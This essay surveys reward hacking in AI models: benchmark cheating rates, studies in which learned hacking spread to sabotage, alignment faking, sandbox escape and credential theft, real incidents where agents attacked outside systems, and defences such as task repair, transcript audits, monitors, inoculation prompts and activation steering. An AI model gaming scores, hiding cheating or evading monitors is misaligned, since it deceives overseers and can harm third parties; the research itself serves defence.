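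All the leading models the researchers tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. These models date from 2025, so their ranking is now less useful than the evidence about what causes gaming. The researchers compared four pairs of open models, each pair being one model before and after reinforcement learning that taught it to reason at length. This training used automatic scoring on material that included mathematics and code. Gaming rose by 32% to 170%, so a model that had gamed 10% of the time would do so 13% to 27% of the time afterwards.

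The rise averaged 301% in the programming and data-entry settings and 43% in the others. We would expect this difference if models had learned tricks on similar tasks during training, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not confirm that without access to the training data. Long reasoning might also make gaming more likely by itself. Some of the rise reflects greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to game them. The rise was smallest for a model whose earlier version had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of other models trained this way.

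Newer models have more tools and more opportunities. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, tested nine agents in ten categories of work. Most of their tasks include a clue to something the agent should not use, such as a log that reveals where another candidate's work is stored. Finding the clue does not count as cheating, but opening the other candidate's work does. In a photograph task, the agent is supposed to work out the location from what it can see, and cheats if it reads a file containing the coordinates. The overall score is the average of the ten categories. It ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. (One category measures sycophancy on a different scale, so the overall score is not strictly a percentage of attempts.)

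A tracker from the AI security company Gray Swan includes some newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, while Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. Fakti.bg reports the same figures. Neither account describes the scenarios or how Gray Swan scored them. Gray Swan must have used repeated attempts or partial scores, because one pass-or-fail attempt at each of 25 scenarios could produce only multiples of 4%.

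| Model | CheatBench, overall | CheatBench, mathematical research | CheatBench, software engineering | Gray Swan tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% | 4.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 10% | 4.1% (Fable 5.2) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 0% | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 98% | 5% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 15% | 50.9% |

In both tests, Opus 5.5 games much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.7, but the tests rank those two in opposite orders. The difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could reflect better training, easier scenarios, or both. Gray Swan lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the organisations that use its services, which is a reason for someone else to check the method. The company says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Google DeepMind's model had the worst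 reported score even though Google DeepMind is on Gray Swan's list.

A single score also hides large differences between tasks. More than half of Opus 5.5's total on CheatBench came from mathematical research, where the agent was supposed to prove a conjecture independently but could open an archive containing a claimed proof. The software that connects a model to its tools can also affect how often it cheats. Phan and colleagues first ran Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 in Meta's own software, where it cheated 42% of the time, leaving out the sycophancy category. In a general-purpose program, the rate was 97%. The same change barely affected GPT-6 Astra's average.

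Researchers also calculate cheating rates differently. If a model tries 100 tasks, solves 20 honestly and passes 5 more by cheating, it cheated in 5% of its attempts but 20% of its successes. The audits cited in *Every Model Cheats* found that 16 of 464 successes on a set of security exercises, or 3.4%, came from looking up published solutions or overwriting tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports a much higher share from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Cursor used an AI model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, and the reviewer classified 63% of the successful ones as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out. These figures can't be combined into one rate for current models, but together they are strong evidence that gaming has persisted in models whose developers were trying to prevent it.

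### Whether models recognise what they are doing

Unlike the robot arm that flipped its brick, language models can often tell what people want. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models were exploiting faults in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When METR asked the models about such strategies, they disavowed them and showed that they understood users did not want this. METR concluded that the models seemed to understand the users' goals but to be misaligned with them.

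Phan and colleagues report a case in which Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After a checking program had rejected seven of its designs, the model searched for a colleague's submission. In its recorded reasoning, it wrote that using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities, so it should not look at the file. In its next action, it opened the file and read the beginning. Better comprehension would not have helped, because the model had already judged correctly that it should not look.

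Models do not always acknowledge gaming so readily. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that every model it gave its cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When the institute questioned models afterwards, they often failed to admit it, and they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. An evaluator therefore can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated.

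Even if models understand that users don't want gaming, telling them not to do it only partly works. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues forbade the particular trick in each setting, gaming fell almost to zero in the sales task but by less in the programming tasks. They also told models that they could skip a task they could not solve, which brought gaming in the data-entry setting below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. This worked less well in the programming settings, where some models gamed as much as before or slightly more.

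Real users rarely know which trick to forbid, so Phan and colleagues tried general reminders such as "Don't cheat!" These could greatly reduce cheating but did not reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher after a reminder to submit its own work. Agents also did not cheat less in the runs where they said they suspected someone was testing their honesty.

Some apparent cheating comes from a reasonable reading of an unclear request. An earlier chess test asked agents to beat the best available chess algorithms, which could suggest that using a chess engine was acceptable. When Phan and colleagues asked agents to demonstrate their chess ability with other players, cheating fell sharply. This supports clarifying what people mean before a system acts, but it doesn't explain the protein case, in which the model had stated the boundary itself.

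### Whether feedback on conversations repairs the habit

A developer might use automatic scoring to teach skill and human feedback to teach good behaviour. This works only if a model that people have trained to behave well in conversation also behaves well when it runs code with no one reading along.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, they gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also developed other bad behaviour that the researchers had not trained into it. It considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined criminals and pretended to follow safety rules. When asked to help with code for the safety study itself, it wrote a weakened tool for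 detecting misaligned models.

After RLHF, the model appeared aligned in chats but remained misaligned in programming tasks. This may be because a model that has improved only in conversations gives the same replies to the prompts people rate as one that has improved everywhere, so both earn the same reward.

An average can conceal the part that is left. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of chats and 40% of programming tasks, and feedback on chats reduces these to 1% and 38% (the numbers are invented). If nine-tenths of a developer's test cases are chats, the overall rate falls from

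0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 40% = 31%

to

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 38% = 4.7%

and the developer might conclude that the problem was nearly solved. Almost everything that remains is in the programming tasks, where the model can do the most damage.

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers reported a larger experiment in which they trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew to be hackable. Each environment consists of a task, its tools and its scoring program. The model learned to hack the tasks, and went on to do worse things in simulations. It broke out of a restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key, in one case after describing those systems as real. It also tried to evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

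The trained model's written reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader or getting a high score. But the model appeared aligned where there was no clear grader, or no way to earn a higher score by behaving badly. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task. They found its bad behaviour, which depended on the situation, very hard to detect with ordinary tests.

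This is a serious problem for human feedback. When someone asks a chatbot for advice about a difficult colleague, there is no visible grader, so a model like this one would probably give a good answer and earn a good rating. Evaluators would learn almost nothing from a million such ratings about what the model does when it finds an answer key. They would have to observe it on scored tasks where it could cheat.

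Both experiments were deliberately constructed. MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied the hints about hacking, and the 2026 researchers chose environments they already knew were faulty. They considered the result a plausible picture of training without Anthropic's usual efforts to prevent and detect hacking. The experiments are good evidence that rewarded hacking can spread to other behaviour, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

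Other results suggest that how far reward hacking spreads depends on the model and the tasks. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training on examples of hacks that did minor harm raised successful hacking on tasks involving serious harm from 28% to 78%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which makes such transfer easier. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI prepared about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, but found it harder than expected to produce hacking through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they were using tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to another. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily when the researchers trained them on examples of hacking.

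Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are also cautious in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rated reward hacking only "weakly plausible" as a property that could contribute to people losing control of AI. The rating reflects the quality of the evidence, not a probability. Two independent studies had found that simple gaming could lead to direct tampering with a reward, but the rates were low and nobody had confirmed that it arose under natural conditions. The review covers systems up to mid-2025, so it includes neither Anthropic's 2026 experiment nor the incidents of that summer.

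### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, with reduced safeguards, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Phan and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's account, the agents compromised research infrastructure before breaching Hugging Face, and reward gaming was a contributing factor.

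Meek and colleagues, citing METR, attribute the break-in by this swarm of agents largely to misconfigured training environments, which the agents had hacked to increase their reward. The agents were still pursuing the score they had been given, but on another company's computers.

Anthropic's experiment makes it more plausible that hacking during training contributed to behaviour like this, because its model acted similarly in a simulation based on the incident. The experiment can't establish why OpenAI's agents behaved as they did.

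Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended, but that the models should still have behaved properly when the isolation failed.

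### Repairing the tasks

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding the trick. A person can correct a faulty test, and a developer can move answers that are within the model's reach. In the example with eight attempts, correcting the faulty test lets the correct programs score, but the program with stored answers loses its reward only if the developer also adds inputs it has no stored answers for.

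A repaired task can also reward a model for honestly reporting failure. Suppose a model scores 0 for reporting a faulty test and 1 for passing it with a trick. Training will favour the trick even if it works only one time in ten. If an accurate report scores 0.5, the trick has to work more than half the time to score higher on average. This reduces the incentive to use the trick but does not remove it, and the scoring program has to be able to distinguish an accurate report from an excuse.

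Wolf and colleagues found that updating a reward model doesn't necessarily undo what a model has already learned, but developers can return to an earlier copy of the model. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic did this after its agents learned to address reviewers their instructions had never mentioned and to add excessive disclaimers to satisfy a reward for honesty. The disclaimers show that models can game even a reward meant to prevent gaming.

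The larger difficulty is finding the faults. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to repair or remove environments that encourage bad behaviour, but that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. Phan and colleagues found one reason when they gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro some of the same tasks as newer agents. The older models came across fewer of the planted clues and followed up fewer of those they found. An environment that seemed safe with an older model may therefore contain a loophole that a newer one will find.

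### Reading samples of transcripts

People can look for faults by reading a random sample of what a model did. If a share f of transcripts contains a hack and a person reads n of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 2% of transcripts contain a hack, an auditor who reads 150 has a 95% chance of seeing one. Sampling therefore works well against common hacks, and finding one may be enough to repair the task. But if only one transcript in 10,000 contains a hack, reading 150 gives a chance of about 1.5%, and the auditor would have to read about 30,000 to reach 95%. An auditor who recognises only half the hacks they read would need to read about 60,000.

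The Anthropic incidents show how much this matters for rare but serious behaviour. Anthropic found the first three, which involved six runs, by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. The search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident came to light later. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. Reading those at one minute each would take a person more than 75 years of full-time work.

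AI reviewers are therefore unavoidable at this scale, but people still have to check them. Meek and colleagues had a language model label which parts of a transcript showed hacking, then compared its labels with labels made by people. The model scored 0.784 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. If misses and false alarms were equally common, the model would have missed about a fifth of the hacking passages, and about a fifth of the passages it flagged would have contained no hacking.

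A reviewer can also trust a model's own account too much. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they caught the other incidents but would have missed its most serious one, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the whole environment as simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. OpenAI likewise concluded, in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. Transcripts also record what a model did, and an auditor who compares those actions with the stated reasons is harder to mislead.

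If developers use a monitor's verdict as a penalty during training, a model can earn more reward either by avoiding the behaviour or by avoiding detection. Mazeika told IT Brew that training might inadvertently teach models to cover their tracks, and that this had been mainly a theoretical worry until recently. Developers can avoid creating that incentive by using an audit to repair the task, because the behaviour then stops earning extra reward whether or not anyone detects it.

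### Changing what a model learns from a hack

Some hacks will get past both repairs and audits, so researchers have looked for ways to limit the damage they do. MacDiarmid and colleagues changed the instructions the model saw during training. According to The Decoder, strict warnings against reward hacking led to much more misaligned behaviour elsewhere, while instructions that allowed or encouraged hacking, which the researchers call inoculation prompts, greatly reduced it.

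If the instructions forbid hacking but the scoring program rewards it, each successful hack also trains the model to ignore what people have told it. If the instructions allow hacking, the same action is consistent with doing as people ask, much as bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a liar. The researchers theorize that permission breaks the link between manipulating a reward and other kinds of misconduct, so learning one no longer leads the model to the other.

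Under inoculation, a model with permission to return stored answers still produces programs that don't work, and it may get better at finding loopholes. The method limits how far the habit spreads but leaves the faulty reward in place, so developers still have to repair the task. The evidence comes from a model that the researchers had set up to hack. Anthropic says it already uses the technique, which suggests the company found it practical but is not an independent test.

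Warnings seem to work differently once training is over. Meek and colleagues gave the finished model Qwen3.5-27B a list of principles against reward hacking and tested it on programming problems with deliberately garbled tests, which only a false solution could pass. The principles worked well, but the researchers expect them to work less well in very long tasks, where the software shortens earlier text to save space, or where many agents work together and may receive conflicting instructions.

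They also tried changing the model's internal activity directly. From labelled transcripts, they found a direction v in that activity that separates passages in which the model hacks from passages in which it declines to. If h is the model's activity at some moment and p = v·h is how far it points in the hacking direction, they replace h with

h − max(0, p − τ) v

where τ is a threshold. If τ is 3 and p is 5, this removes two units of the hacking direction, and if p is 2, it changes nothing. The method significantly reduced hacking without a correspondingly large loss of ability, and directions found in programming tasks also reduced hacking in tasks without code. It depends on labelled examples, though, so someone has to have recognised a kind of hack, or one much like it, before the method can suppress it.
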